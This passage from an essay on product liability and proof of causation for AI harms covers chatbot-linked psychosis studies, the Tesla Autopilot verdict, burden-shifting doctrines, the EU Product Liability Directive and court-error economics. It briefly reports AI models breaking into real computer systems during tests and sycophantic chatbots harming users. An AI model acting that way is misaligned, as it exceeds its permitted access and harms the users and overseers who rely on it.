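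Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the health records of a large American medical centre to estimate how common chatbot-linked psychosis is and to describe the patients. This is a clear improvement on single cases, but calculating a relative risk would also require the rate of psychosis among similar people who do not use chatbots.

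OpenAI has reported that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The figure does not show how many of them were lonely or ill beforehand. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained use of AI companions predicts lower well-being, partly through less contact with other people. As in the social media studies, the lower well-being may have come before the use.

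Randomised trials avoid this problem, though implant researchers could hardly run them. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, and a follow-up four weeks later found that the word games were more habit-forming. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a larger trial, which assigned 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a challenging one, a neutral one or none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal problems over three weeks. The sycophantic chatbot made dealing with other people feel harder and less rewarding.

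The two results are compatible because the smaller trial tested companionship in general, while the larger one tested flattery. The larger trial is more useful to a plaintiff because it isolates a feature the developer can control and includes a group with no chatbot. But it measured attitudes rather than illness. If a disorder begins in 10 of every 100,000 people a year, researchers who followed 1,400 people for three weeks would expect less than a hundredth of a case. An expert could cite the trial to show that flattery affects people, but would need other evidence that it makes some of them ill.

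Evidence about the individual can be much stronger. Suppose the man with bipolar disorder had ordered more medicine in the morning, asked the chatbot at noon whether he needed it, and cancelled the order ten minutes after the reply. A jury could reasonably think it very likely that the reply changed his decision, even without testimony from an epidemiologist. If he had been complaining about side effects for months and had already skipped doses, the jury might put the chance well below 50%. No one can observe what he would have done without the reply, so his own messages may be the best evidence of it.

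### Crash data in Benavides v. Tesla

Plaintiffs can use such evidence only if they can get it, a problem that arose with cars before it arose with chatbots. In April 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, crashed in Florida, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Electrek (2025), a news site that reviewed the trial transcript, reports that within about three minutes the car sent Tesla a file of video and sensor data and deleted its own copy. The police and the plaintiffs tried for years to obtain the data. The Spokesman-Review reports that a hacker working for the plaintiffs found it on a chip from the car, and that Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along. Tesla said it had made a mistake and honestly believed the data was not there.

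In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found the driver, who admitted he had been distracted, 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. The jury valued the losses of Angulo and of Benavides Leon's parents at $129 million. Tesla's share was about $42.5 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, as Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025) reports.

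Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) explains that the plaintiffs mainly faulted Autopilot's design for letting drivers use it on roads it was not designed for and for doing too little to keep them attentive. The data could help show what the car did in the last seconds, but it could not show directly whether a better warning would have made the driver look up. Chatbot cases raise the same kind of question about what a person would have done. But if Tesla had blocked Autopilot on that road, the system could not have been steering there, whatever the driver was thinking. It was also clear without a study that the car had injured the two people it hit, whereas the last step in causation is rarely so simple in a chatbot case.

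Missing data can also decide a case for the defendant, because a system's design hardly matters if the plaintiffs cannot prove that the system was on. Fortune (2023) reports on a California trial over the death of Micah Lee, whose Tesla left a freeway and hit a tree. Tesla argued that Lee had been drinking and that there was no evidence he had switched on Autopilot, and the jury found for the company.

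Chatbot users may have their own copy of a conversation, but the hidden instructions, the filters and the model are normally on the developer's computers. Unlike the Benavides family, users have no chip from which a hacker could recover this evidence. Courts can penalise a company that destroys evidence, but a company can also miss evidence by accident. In 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had left out some relevant transcripts. The company found a fourth case, from January, while gathering material for METR, an outside group that investigates AI models. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

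Anthropic gave METR wide access to its transcripts and let its employees share confidential information with METR. A plaintiff suing an AI developer will probably get far less access. If her lawyer receives only the conversations that the developer's own search found, he may have no way of knowing what the search missed.

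## Who bears the doubt when causation cannot be proved

When the evidence cannot settle causation, the plaintiff normally loses because she has the burden of proof. The man with bipolar disorder who could show only a 40% chance that a missing filter caused his manic episode would get nothing. But Ramakrishnan observes that courts often relax the ordinary rules when those rules would shut out a whole category of people with plausible claims. Relaxing them is easiest to defend when the defendant could have produced the missing evidence, and much harder when nobody knows whether the product can cause the injury at all.

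### Missing warnings and safeguards

If a company fails to warn of a danger, the injured person has to prove that she would have obeyed a warning she never saw. Many American courts apply a heeding presumption, which assumes she would have obeyed unless the company offers evidence that she wouldn't have. Ramakrishnan's example is *Payne v. Soft Sheen Products* (1985), a suit in Washington, D.C., over a hair product.

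The presumption suits AI fairly well because a developer can test a warning by showing it to a random half of its users and seeing whether they follow fewer dangerous suggestions, which an injured user cannot do. The presumption is less convincing for someone deep in a delusion, who may ignore any warning. It also isn't available everywhere. In *Motus v. Pfizer* (2001), a case over a suicide blamed on an antidepressant, a federal court declined to apply it under California law.

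The causal-link rule covers other kinds of carelessness. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), doctors at a naval hospital mistakenly told Patricia Zuchowicz to take twice the maximum recommended dose of a drug, and she developed a rare and fatal lung disease. Her side's experts persuaded the trial judge that the drug caused the disease. It was harder to show that the overdose caused it, since a normal dose might have done so too and hardly anyone had taken so much. Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that prescribing an overdose is careless because it makes such side effects more likely. If a careless act raises the risk of a particular kind of accident and an accident of that kind happens, the court may find that the carelessness caused it, and the defendant has to produce evidence that it didn't.

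This rule would help with breach causation in many AI cases. Leaving out a filter on medical advice is careless because it makes dangerous advice more likely, and dangerous advice is what the user received. But the rule goes too far when the injury is common. In the earlier example, a chatbot caused 200 of the 1,200 cases of a disorder among its users. If the chatbot's design was careless, all 1,200 users with the disorder could invoke the rule, because the design raised the risk for each of them. Zuchowicz's disease was so rare that coincidence was unlikely, and Calabresi wrote of a strong causal link. Courts that apply his rule to chatbots should require both general causation and a large increase in risk.

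Sometimes courts go further and make the defendant disprove causation. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and his young son drowned in a motel pool in California. The motel had neither a lifeguard nor the warning sign that the law required in place of one, and nobody saw what happened. The state's supreme court made the motel prove that its carelessness was not the cause, partly because a lifeguard would have been a witness. The same reasoning fits a developer that should have monitored conversations for signs of danger and didn't, because monitoring could have protected the user and recorded what went wrong.

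### When several companies could be responsible

In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the doubt was about which company had caused the harm. Judith Sindell blamed her tumours on DES, a drug her mother had taken in pregnancy to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES to the same formula, and after so many years she could not tell whose pills her mother had taken. California's supreme court let her sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES sold. Each would pay a percentage of her damages equal to its market share unless it proved it could not have made the pills.

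Lior thinks market-share liability suits AI because a few large companies dominate the industry, their models work in similar ways, and some harms may appear only years later. The threat of paying for harm a rival caused would also encourage companies to keep track of their own products. But Lior acknowledges that courts have been reluctant to apply the rule beyond DES because it requires interchangeable products.

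The courts' reluctance makes sense for AI. Because the pills were identical, a company that sold a tenth of them probably caused about a tenth of the harm. But AI models can differ enormously, as they did in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated hacking challenges. Suppose two developers each have half the market, but one's model causes 90 of every 100 injuries. Market-share liability would make the safer developer pay for 50 of those injuries, although its model caused only ten. The rule would work better if several companies hosted exact copies of the same open-weight model and a victim could not tell whose copy had injured her. Most chatbot users don't need the rule because they know which chatbot they used.

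Ramakrishnan considers asbestos by far the most important practical example of courts relaxing proof of causation. A shipyard worker with cancer might have breathed fibres from a dozen companies' products, and no doctor could say which fibres started the tumour. In *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997), California's supreme court held that such a worker need not prove whose fibres started it, only that a company's product had contributed substantially to the total amount he inhaled, and so to his risk of cancer.

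The asbestos rule from *Rutherford* could help a teenager who confided in three chatbots that all encouraged her to starve herself. She could recover damages from each developer without showing whose chatbot's messages made her ill. But when *Rutherford* was decided, scientists had long known that asbestos causes cancer. The rule resolves doubt about whose product contributed to an illness, and it would be a mistake to use it where the doubt is whether chatbots cause the illness at all.

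### Lost chances

Sometimes a defendant's carelessness takes away a person's chance of avoiding harm, though the harm might have happened anyway. Ramakrishnan cites *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), in which a ship's captain made no attempt to rescue a sailor whom nobody had seen for more than five hours. The sailor may well have drowned by then, but the appeals court ordered full damages. A family could make a similar argument if a developer's system flagged a suicidal user and no one intervened.

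Full damages seem excessive when the chance of rescue was slim. Some states instead treat the lost chance as the injury. In *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), a late diagnosis cut a lung cancer patient's chance of surviving five years from 39% to 25%. He would probably have died either way, so his family would ordinarily have lost, but Washington's supreme court allowed the claim. Courts that accept such claims often multiply the full damages by the chance lost. If full damages for his death were $1 million, his family would receive 14%, or $140,000.

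That formula undercharges the defendant. Of 100 such patients, 75 die after a late diagnosis and 61 would have died after a prompt one, so the delay kills 14. If only the 75 families who lost someone sue, together they receive $10.5 million for $14 million of harm. Each family would need about $187,000 for the total to match the harm.

Loss of a chance suits cases where a chatbot gave bad medical advice, since doctors know how the odds of survival fall as treatment for a heart attack is delayed. It suits suicide cases less well, because nobody has comparable figures for users whom a chatbot failed to refer for help. Many states also limit the doctrine to claims against doctors, and a California appeals court rejected it in *Dumas v. Cooney* (1991).

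### Malfunctions and destroyed evidence

When a Coca-Cola bottle exploded in a waitress's hand, she could not say what the bottler had done wrong. In *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling* (1944), California's supreme court let the jury infer carelessness from the accident, under the doctrine of res ipsa loquitur. Many states now similarly let juries infer a product defect from a clear malfunction.

Ramakrishnan wants to extend this idea to careless AI developers. One version of the rule applies only if the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury, and he thinks it would rarely help. He prefers a version that depends on whether such accidents usually result from carelessness. Under either version, the inference is most useful when the injury follows directly from the malfunction, as when an AI agent empties a stranger's bank account.

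A jury may also draw an adverse inference, which means assuming that evidence a party destroyed would have hurt that party's case. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* (2004), bank employees deleted emails after the bank's lawyers had told them to keep everything relevant to a discrimination suit. The judge decided to tell the jury it could assume the emails were unfavourable to the bank, and the jury later awarded the plaintiff about $29 million.

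Since 2015, a federal judge can tell jurors they may presume that lost electronic evidence was unfavorable to the party that lost it only if that party meant to deprive the other side of it. If the party was merely careless, the judge can only repair the damage, for instance by letting the jury hear that the evidence is missing. The duty to preserve evidence also begins only when a lawsuit is foreseeable, so a developer that routinely deletes old models and logs after three months may face no penalty if the first complaint arrives in the fourth month. The rule deters deliberate destruction but gives developers little reason to keep good records from the start.

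### Paying in proportion to the probability

Under the ordinary rule, a plaintiff recovers full damages if the probability that the defendant caused the injury is above 50%, and nothing otherwise. Under proportional liability, the defendant pays each plaintiff full damages multiplied by that probability. Suppose 100 people each suffer a $1 million injury, and the product is equally likely to have caused each one.

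| Chance that the product caused each injury | Harm the product did | Damages under the all-or-nothing rule | Proportional damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $40 million | $0 | $40 million |
| 60% | $60 million | $100 million | $60 million |

When no one can prove which injuries a firm's AI system caused, the all-or-nothing rule makes the firm pay for all of them or none. If the system caused 40 of 100 injuries, the firm pays nothing and has no financial reason to prevent any of the harm. If it caused 60, the firm also pays for the 40 it did not cause, and may withdraw a useful product.

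The rule also distorts the value of safety measures. Suppose the firm at 60% finds a safeguard that prevents 24 of its 60 injuries. It has now caused 36 of the remaining 76, or 47%, so preventing $24 million of harm reduces its damages from $100 million to nothing. It then has no financial reason to prevent the other 36 injuries. With proportional damages, it would save exactly $24 million and still owe $36 million.

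One objection is that proportional damages are unfair to individuals. At 40%, the 40 people the product injured receive less than half of what they lost, and 60 people it never harmed receive $400,000 each. At 60%, the all-or-nothing rule also pays the wrong people, but it misdirects less money. It overpays 40 people by $1 million each, or $40 million in total. Proportional damages underpay 60 people by $400,000 each and overpay 40 by $600,000 each, or $48 million in total. The evidence scholar David Kaye defended the all-or-nothing rule on similar grounds in 1982. That rule is better at getting money to the right people, although proportional liability does more to make the firm pay for the harm it does.

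Britain tried a form of proportional liability for workers with mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the House of Lords limited each careless employer's liability to its share of the risk. Many employers had gone out of business, so some families would have received only a fraction of their losses. Within three months Parliament restored full damages for that disease.

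The number of claims is a practical problem for proportional liability. Under the all-or-nothing rule, none of the 1,200 users in the earlier example could win on the statistics alone, so few would sue. Proportional liability would entitle all 1,200 to about $167,000 each for a $1 million injury, or $200 million in total. If each side spent $100,000 per case, lawyers and experts would cost $240 million. A court could reduce this cost by setting the percentage once for everyone in coordinated litigation, perhaps with advice from a science panel.

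Critics also object that proportional awards are falsely precise. The strongest study behind the acetaminophen claims puts the probability of causation at 59% but is consistent with anything from 29% to 76%, so awarding exactly 59% of the damages would suggest far more knowledge than anyone has. Yet small errors can matter more under the ordinary rule. If a jury puts the probability at 55% when it is really 45%, the defendant with 100 cases overpays by $10 million under proportional liability and by $100 million under the ordinary rule.

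The objection is stronger when the product may be harmless. If an expert persuades a jury that there is a 10% chance a product caused each injury, and it caused none, the firm pays $10 million for injuries it did not cause, whereas under the ordinary rule it would pay nothing. Courts could avoid this by requiring plaintiffs to prove general causation by a preponderance of the evidence, and using proportional damages only for the remaining doubt about which plaintiffs the product injured. This approach would suit chatbots if researchers established a reliable relative risk, but they are far from doing so.

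### The European Union's presumptions

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, keeps full damages but makes causation easier to prove. It replaces a 1985 law. Liability is strict, and "product" now expressly includes software. Free and open-source software is exempt only if nobody developed or supplied it in the course of business, so a company that publishes a model's weights to promote its paid services may well be liable. The harm can include medically recognised damage to mental health, which matters for chatbot cases.

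A claimant who shows that her claim is plausible can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. American plaintiffs already have broad rights of this kind, but such rights are new in much of Europe. According to the directive's preamble, as Lexaris reproduces it, the developer may have to create new documents by compiling or classifying the evidence it has.

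The claimant still has to prove the defect, the harm and the causal link between them, but the court must make certain presumptions in her favour:

- The product was defective if the developer fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm.
- The defect caused the harm if the claimant has established the defect and the harm is of a kind typically consistent with it.
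- Either or both are true if technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, and the claimant shows that what she cannot prove is likely.

The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of complexity, and the claimant can show that proof is too difficult without explaining how the AI system works. A product that lacks logging required by law also counts as breaking a safety rule. Missing records could therefore help a European claimant prove the defect, though not the causal link, without her having to prove that anyone meant to destroy them.

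The man with bipolar disorder would have a better chance in Europe. He could argue that a chatbot that tells patients to stop their medicine is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and is therefore defective. If the court agreed, and also accepted that a manic episode is a typical result of such advice, it would presume causation. The developer would then have to produce evidence against it, such as messages showing that he had already been skipping doses. The presumption about obvious malfunctions would not help him much, because he would first have to show that the malfunction caused his episode.

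Someone who blamed a chatbot for psychosis would find this harder, because the preamble says courts should decide what harm is typical mainly from similar cases, and there are few. She would probably rely on the presumption for complex cases and try to show that causation was likely. The directive does not define "likely". The preamble contrasts it with the high degree of probability that many European courts normally require, so it may mean something close to the American standard of more likely than not. If so, a European claimant who showed a 40% chance that the chatbot caused her psychosis would still lose.

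European courts were moving this way before the directive. Mondaq's *Defective by Design* describes *Sanofi Pasteur* (2017), in which the EU's Court of Justice let national courts infer from serious, specific and consistent evidence that a vaccine had caused an illness, even without scientific consensus. Judges who use that freedom carelessly could repeat the mistakes of the early breast implant trials. In *Boston Scientific* (2015), the same court held that a pacemaker could count as defective if its product group failed unusually often, even without proof of a fault in that particular device. A claimant could make the same argument about a chatbot version that often gives dangerous advice.

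### When the directive applies

The directive covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The EU corrected the wording in May 2026 because the original text left out products released on 9 December. Older products stay under the 1985 law, but a substantial update counts as a new release. A chatbot from 2025 could therefore come under the new rules after major retraining.

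The EU's 27 countries must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many look likely to be late. In August, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and 12 with draft laws. It found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), but as of 4 December Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament. A directive binds governments, not companies, so where the national law is late, an injured person cannot rely on the directive directly against a developer. Courts there must still interpret existing law to match the directive as far as they can.

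National laws will also differ. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed a lower threshold than "excessive" difficulty, which may conflict with the directive. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025) note in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* that most countries with published plans will keep the development risk defence, while Finland will not. This defence protects a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. AI developers will probably rely on it when a model behaves in a way no one foresaw. But the test is the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, so a developer cannot use the defence just because it chose not to look for defects.

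### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

A second proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, would have covered claims based on fault, the European counterpart of negligence. If a claimant proved that a developer was at fault, the court could have presumed that the fault led to the AI system's output. American plaintiffs often find this link, called breach causation, the hardest to prove. The claimant would still have had to show that the output injured her.

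The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. In October 2026 members of the European Parliament argued over reviving it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Socialists and Greens want new liability rules, and one Green member wants them to cover testing and development. The centre-right thinks the EU's AI Act is enough. The withdrawal leaves a gap, because the Product Liability Directive compensates only individuals, and only for certain kinds of harm. A company that loses money when an AI agent breaks into its systems, for example, has to rely on ordinary national law.

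### Bills in the United States

American legislators have done much less about proof of causation. Faegre Drinker's *Significant Drug & Device Developments of 2025* (2025) describes the AI LEAD Act, which senators introduced in September 2025. The bill would let people harmed by an AI system bring a federal product liability claim. This would settle whether AI is a product, but not whether a chatbot caused someone's illness. The bill does not appear to have passed either chamber, and it will lapse unless Congress enacts it before its current term ends in early January 2027.

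Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which would remove the need to prove breach causation, does not appear to have become law either.

California has enacted a narrower change, Assembly Bill 316. Since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. It can still dispute causation in other ways, and the plaintiff still has the burden of proof. In December 2025, however, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a single national framework and a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

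## How much error safety incentives can survive

Courts will sometimes get causation wrong whichever rules they use. Some mistakes weaken a developer's reason to make its product safer, while others mainly make the product more expensive to sell.

As Weil pointed out, random error in the size of awards does the least damage to safety incentives, at least for a risk-neutral company, meaning one that cares only about its average loss. This is less true of a start-up with only $8 million. If juries always awarded $10 million for an injury, it would lose all $8 million, but if half of them awarded $5 million and the other half $15 million, it would lose only $6.5 million on average.

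### Missed injuries and false blame

Mistakes about causation are more serious. Suppose a product causes 10 injuries a year, and another 90 of its users suffer the same injury for other reasons. Each injury costs $1 million, all 100 people sue, and the developer is strictly liable. Courts blame the product in 60% of the cases it caused and 30% of the cases it didn't. The developer can expect to pay:

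(60% × 10 + 30% × 90) × $1 million = $6 million + $27 million = $33 million

The developer would pay $33 million in damages, more than three times the $10 million of harm its product caused. Yet preventing all ten injuries would save it only $6 million, because the other 90 people would still sue and courts would blame the product for 27 of their injuries. The developer would therefore refuse to spend $8 million on a safeguard that prevented $10 million of harm.

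| Courts blame the product when it caused the injury | Courts blame it when it didn't | Developer pays | Developer saves by preventing all the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | $10 million | $10 million |
| 60% | 0% | $6 million | $6 million |
| 100% | 30% | $37 million | $10 million |
| 60% | 30% | $33 million | $6 million |
| 30% | 30% | $30 million | $3 million |

The reward for safety depends only on how often courts recognise the injuries a product caused. Damages for injuries it didn't cause act like a tax on having users. A developer can't reduce that tax by making the product safer, but it can by serving fewer people or leaving the market. Suppose the product earns $25 million a year before damages and does $10 million of harm. It is worth selling, but the developer would withdraw even a perfectly safe version, because it would still expect to pay $27 million in such damages.

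Larger awards can make up for injuries that courts miss, but they also increase what the developer pays for injuries it did not cause. If courts multiplied every award by 1.67, the developer would save the full $10 million by preventing the harm, but its total bill would rise to $55 million, including $45 million for injuries it did not cause.

These figures assume that courts would go on blaming the product just as often after it became safe, but they might not. If studies showed that the new version raised nobody's risk, judges could exclude the plaintiffs' experts, and the developer might save all $33 million. It would then have a reason to spend too much on safety, but what it paid would at least depend on what its product did. This could realistically happen where somebody does the research, since breast implant makers won most of their cases once good studies had appeared.

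### When developers don't know what counts as careful

Under negligence, courts can also make mistakes about how much care the law requires. Craswell and Calfee (1984), in *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards*, showed that this uncertainty can lead to too much care or too little. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, set out the mathematics. They start from the best level of care, where a little more would cost as much as the harm it prevented, and ask whether a defendant would gain by going further:

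gain from a little extra care = (fall in the chance of liability × total harm) − (chance of escaping liability × harm the extra care prevents)

The first part pushes towards too much care, because a slightly more careful defendant is less likely to have to pay at all. The second pushes towards too little, because a defendant who may escape liability doesn't get the full benefit of preventing harm. If the result is positive, the defendant takes too much care.

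The table gives invented figures for a developer choosing how much to test a chatbot. Adequate testing is best for society because it has the lowest total cost.

| | Light testing | Adequate testing | Heavy testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of testing | $2 million | $5 million | $7 million |
| Expected harm | $10 million | $6 million | $5 million |
| Total | $12 million | $11 million | $12 million |
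| Chance a jury finds carelessness, if juries differ a little | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| Developer's expected cost | $11 million | $8 million | $7 million |
| Chance a jury finds carelessness, if juries differ a lot | 55% | 50% | 45% |
| Developer's expected cost | $7.5 million | $8 million | $9.25 million |

The developer chooses heavy testing when juries differ a little, because another $2 million makes it safe from liability, but light testing when they differ a lot, because more testing hardly changes the verdict. *Legal Error* (Schwartz, 1998), a survey of this research, concludes that too much care is the more likely result unless views of the standard vary greatly. Views of what a careful AI developer would do may well vary that much, because courts have decided so few cases.

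The legal scholars Mark Grady and Marcel Kahan object that the result depends on how courts treat breach causation. In Kahan's example, the best fence around a cricket ground is ten feet high, but courts wrongly demand eleven. If the owner has to pay only for harm that an eleven-foot fence would have prevented, he will still build the ten-foot fence, because the extra foot costs more than that harm. He would build the higher fence only if courts also charged him for harm from balls that would have cleared it.

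The same rule would correct the excessive testing in the table. If juries differ a little and charge the developer only for harm that the missing tests would have prevented, the developer chooses adequate testing, because its expected cost is then $5.5 million, compared with $6.1 million with light testing and $7 million with heavy testing.

Breach causation therefore not only makes it harder for plaintiffs to win but also stops developers from paying for harm that no reasonable precaution would have avoided. But it does nothing to make a developer more careful if that developer expects to escape liability altogether, and Calfee and Craswell show that under this rule uncertainty can only reduce care. Requiring less proof of breach causation, as Ramakrishnan suggests, would push developers to take more care, which helps if courts miss many real injuries and is wasteful if they don't. Schwartz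 suspects that courts often ignore breach causation when it is hard to work out, such as when a speeding driver might have hit the pedestrian even at a legal speed.

Calfee and Craswell also question a common remedy for missed cases, dividing the damages by the chance of being held liable, so that a 50% chance doubles them. This remedy is right when a defendant pays only for the extra harm its carelessness caused. If the defendant pays for all the harm, doubling the damages can make defendants who are already too careful even more so, and the best correction may even be to reduce the damages. Courts would need to consider this if they adopted Weil's punitive damages in negligence cases.

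When a developer faces a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to check users' ages, court errors in either direction weaken its reason to comply. Suppose a check costs $3 million and losing a lawsuit would cost $10 million. If courts hold developers liable 80% of the time without a check and 20% of the time with one, the check reduces expected liability by $6 million, so the developer adopts it. If the figures are 60% and 40%, the reduction is only $2 million, and the developer skips the check.

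Baker and Raskolnikov argue in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* that when a legal standard becomes vaguer, a company may adjust its care only slightly, but its risk of punishment rises much more. They think this helps explain why large companies sometimes accept stricter rules in return for clarity.

### The uneasy case against product liability

Lawsuits might not be worth their cost even if courts made no systematic mistakes. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, argue that customers and regulators already push the makers of widely sold products to be safe. Liability is useful only for the extra safety it adds, and for every dollar that reaches an injured consumer, the two sides spend more than a dollar on legal costs.

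Their evidence comes from three industries in which lawsuits surged. Makers of small aircraft spent $24 million on liability claims in 1976 and $210 million in 1986, but the rate of fatal accidents, which was already falling, did not fall any faster. Suits over a childhood vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus rose from two a year in the late 1970s to 217 a year by the mid-1980s, and the vaccine stayed the same. John Graham's study of car deaths from 1950 to 1988 found no measurable benefit from liability. Graham also examined five safety problems, including the exploding fuel tanks of the Ford Pinto, and concluded that manufacturers had responded mainly to regulators and to fear for their reputations, though lawsuits may have hastened some of the changes.

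Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, reply that these studies tested whether safety improved as courts moved from negligence to strict liability or as suits became more common. None of them compared products with and without any liability. Goldberg and Zipursky also consider aircraft and vaccines unusual, because pilots care a great deal about the safety of their planes and biology limits how a manufacturer can redesign a vaccine.

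They add that lawsuits, publicity and regulation strengthen one another. A suit may uncover the documents behind a news story, which then prompts a regulator to act. If nobody could sue, customers and regulators might therefore do less. The paper also cites a 1983 study in which George Eads and Peter Reuter interviewed executives at large companies. The executives said product liability influenced their designs more than regulation or reputation did, but often gave them no clear idea of what to change. One would expect such unclear guidance if verdicts were noisy.

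Goldberg and Zipursky are right that the studies can't justify abolishing liability. Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning also supports more liability for AI than for cars or medicines. They accept that customers put little pressure on companies when a harm is hard to trace or appears years later, which might be true of mental illness after long use of a chatbot. Like Weil, they think the case for liability is stronger when a company injures strangers. American regulation of AI is also much weaker than regulation of aircraft. Polinsky and Shavell's scepticism about liability fits robotaxis better, because crashes are easy to see and reporters and regulators watch them closely.

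De Chiara, Manna and Singh reach a similar conclusion in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (2025), using a mathematical model of AI systems that state falsehoods. Because users can't see how much a developer has invested in accuracy, only the prospect of liability gives it a reason to invest. But making the developer liable also gives a doctor or engineer who uses the system less reason to check its answers. They would make the user liable instead when that checking is critical.

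### How well malpractice payments follow the facts

Researchers have measured legal error best in medicine. In *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (2006), Studdert, Mello and colleagues had doctors review 1,452 closed claims from five American insurers. The doctors judged whether the patient was injured and whether a medical error caused the injury, which is close to judging both breach and causation.

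| | Reviewers found that an error caused the injury | Reviewers found an injury but no error |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 889 | 515 |
| Share paid | 73% | 28% |
| Average payment when paid | $521,560 | $313,205 |
| Expected payment per claim | About $383,000 | About $88,000 |

A doctor who avoided an error reduced the expected payment by about 77%, even if the patient still sued. The share of claims paid rose steadily with the strength of the evidence, from 19% when reviewers saw little or no sign of error to 84% when they were virtually certain there was one. This is good evidence that an inaccurate liability system can still reward care.

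Settlements made up roughly nine in ten of the payments for injuries without an error. Patients won only 9% of the claims without an error that went to trial, whereas 34% of those that ended out of court led to a payment. Juries were more likely to wrongly deny payment than to wrongly grant it, since patients won only 43% of the trials in which reviewers had found an error. But weak claims were more likely to reach trial, so the disputed claims there may have been unusually hard to judge.

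The reviewers were told to ignore how each claim had ended, but they knew the outcome and it could have influenced them. When a second doctor reviewed some of the files, the two reviewers agreed least about missed or late diagnoses. Those cases most resemble a claim that a chatbot failed to help a suicidal user, because both require judging what earlier action would have changed. Courts may do even worse with chatbots, because the science is newer.

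*Health and life insurance as an alternative to malpractice tort law* takes a harsher view. It argues that patients pursue few real injuries, that many invalid claims succeed, and that results can correlate with the evidence without being accurate. The first point is the most damaging. Studdert and colleagues also note that the great majority of patients injured by negligence never sue. If one in ten sued and 73% of those received payment, doctors and their insurers would pay for about 7% of the injuries. A developer's incentive weakens in the same way when people made ill by a chatbot don't suspect it.

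The system is also slow and expensive. Claims took an average of five years to resolve after the injury, and lawyers, experts and other overheads cost 54 cents for every dollar of compensation.

### Whether malpractice law makes care safer

Tying malpractice payments to error improves safety only if doctors respond, and the evidence that they do is weak. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies and found that most showed no link between liability risk and quality of care. It found no evidence that greater liability risk reduced avoidable hospital stays or readmissions.

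*Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), an editorial published with the review, warns that combining subtle changes in the law with differences in claims and insurance premiums may have hidden a real effect. Doctors also tend to know little about the law and may not notice when it changes, in which case they can't respond to the new incentive.

Newer work also supports this. In *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026) assessed more than 100 pieces of evidence on laws that limit malpractice suits. They conclude that caps on damages for pain and suffering reduce doctors' legal risk without generally making patients worse off, but acknowledge that a study that finds no effect may be too imprecise to detect one. The Kentucky Hospital Association, whose members benefit from such caps, funded the review.

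The standard of care that doctors must meet may affect treatment more than the damages they risk paying. Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does medical malpractice law improve health care quality*, used hospital records to compare states that changed their standard of care. They found signs that treatment improved when the law began to require better care, but no sign that it worsened after states capped damages. If developers respond to liability as doctors do, a court that explains which precaution was missing could improve safety more than one that only awards a large sum.

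There is also some evidence of the excessive care that Craswell and Calfee predicted. Courtemanche and Garuccio describe a study of American military bases, which found that doctors gave fewer diagnostic procedures to active-duty patients, who cannot sue for malpractice. Elsewhere the evidence is mixed. *Defensive healthcare practice* cites a review in which about half the studies of malpractice reform found lower health spending and half found no significant change.

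How doctors respond to liability is an imperfect guide to how AI developers will respond. Most doctors have insurance that pays the award, and they have strong professional reasons to avoid hurting patients regardless of the law. A large developer can change a product for millions of users at once and has lawyers who follow every ruling, so it may respond more than doctors do to both good and bad rulings.

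### What lawsuits did to medical implants

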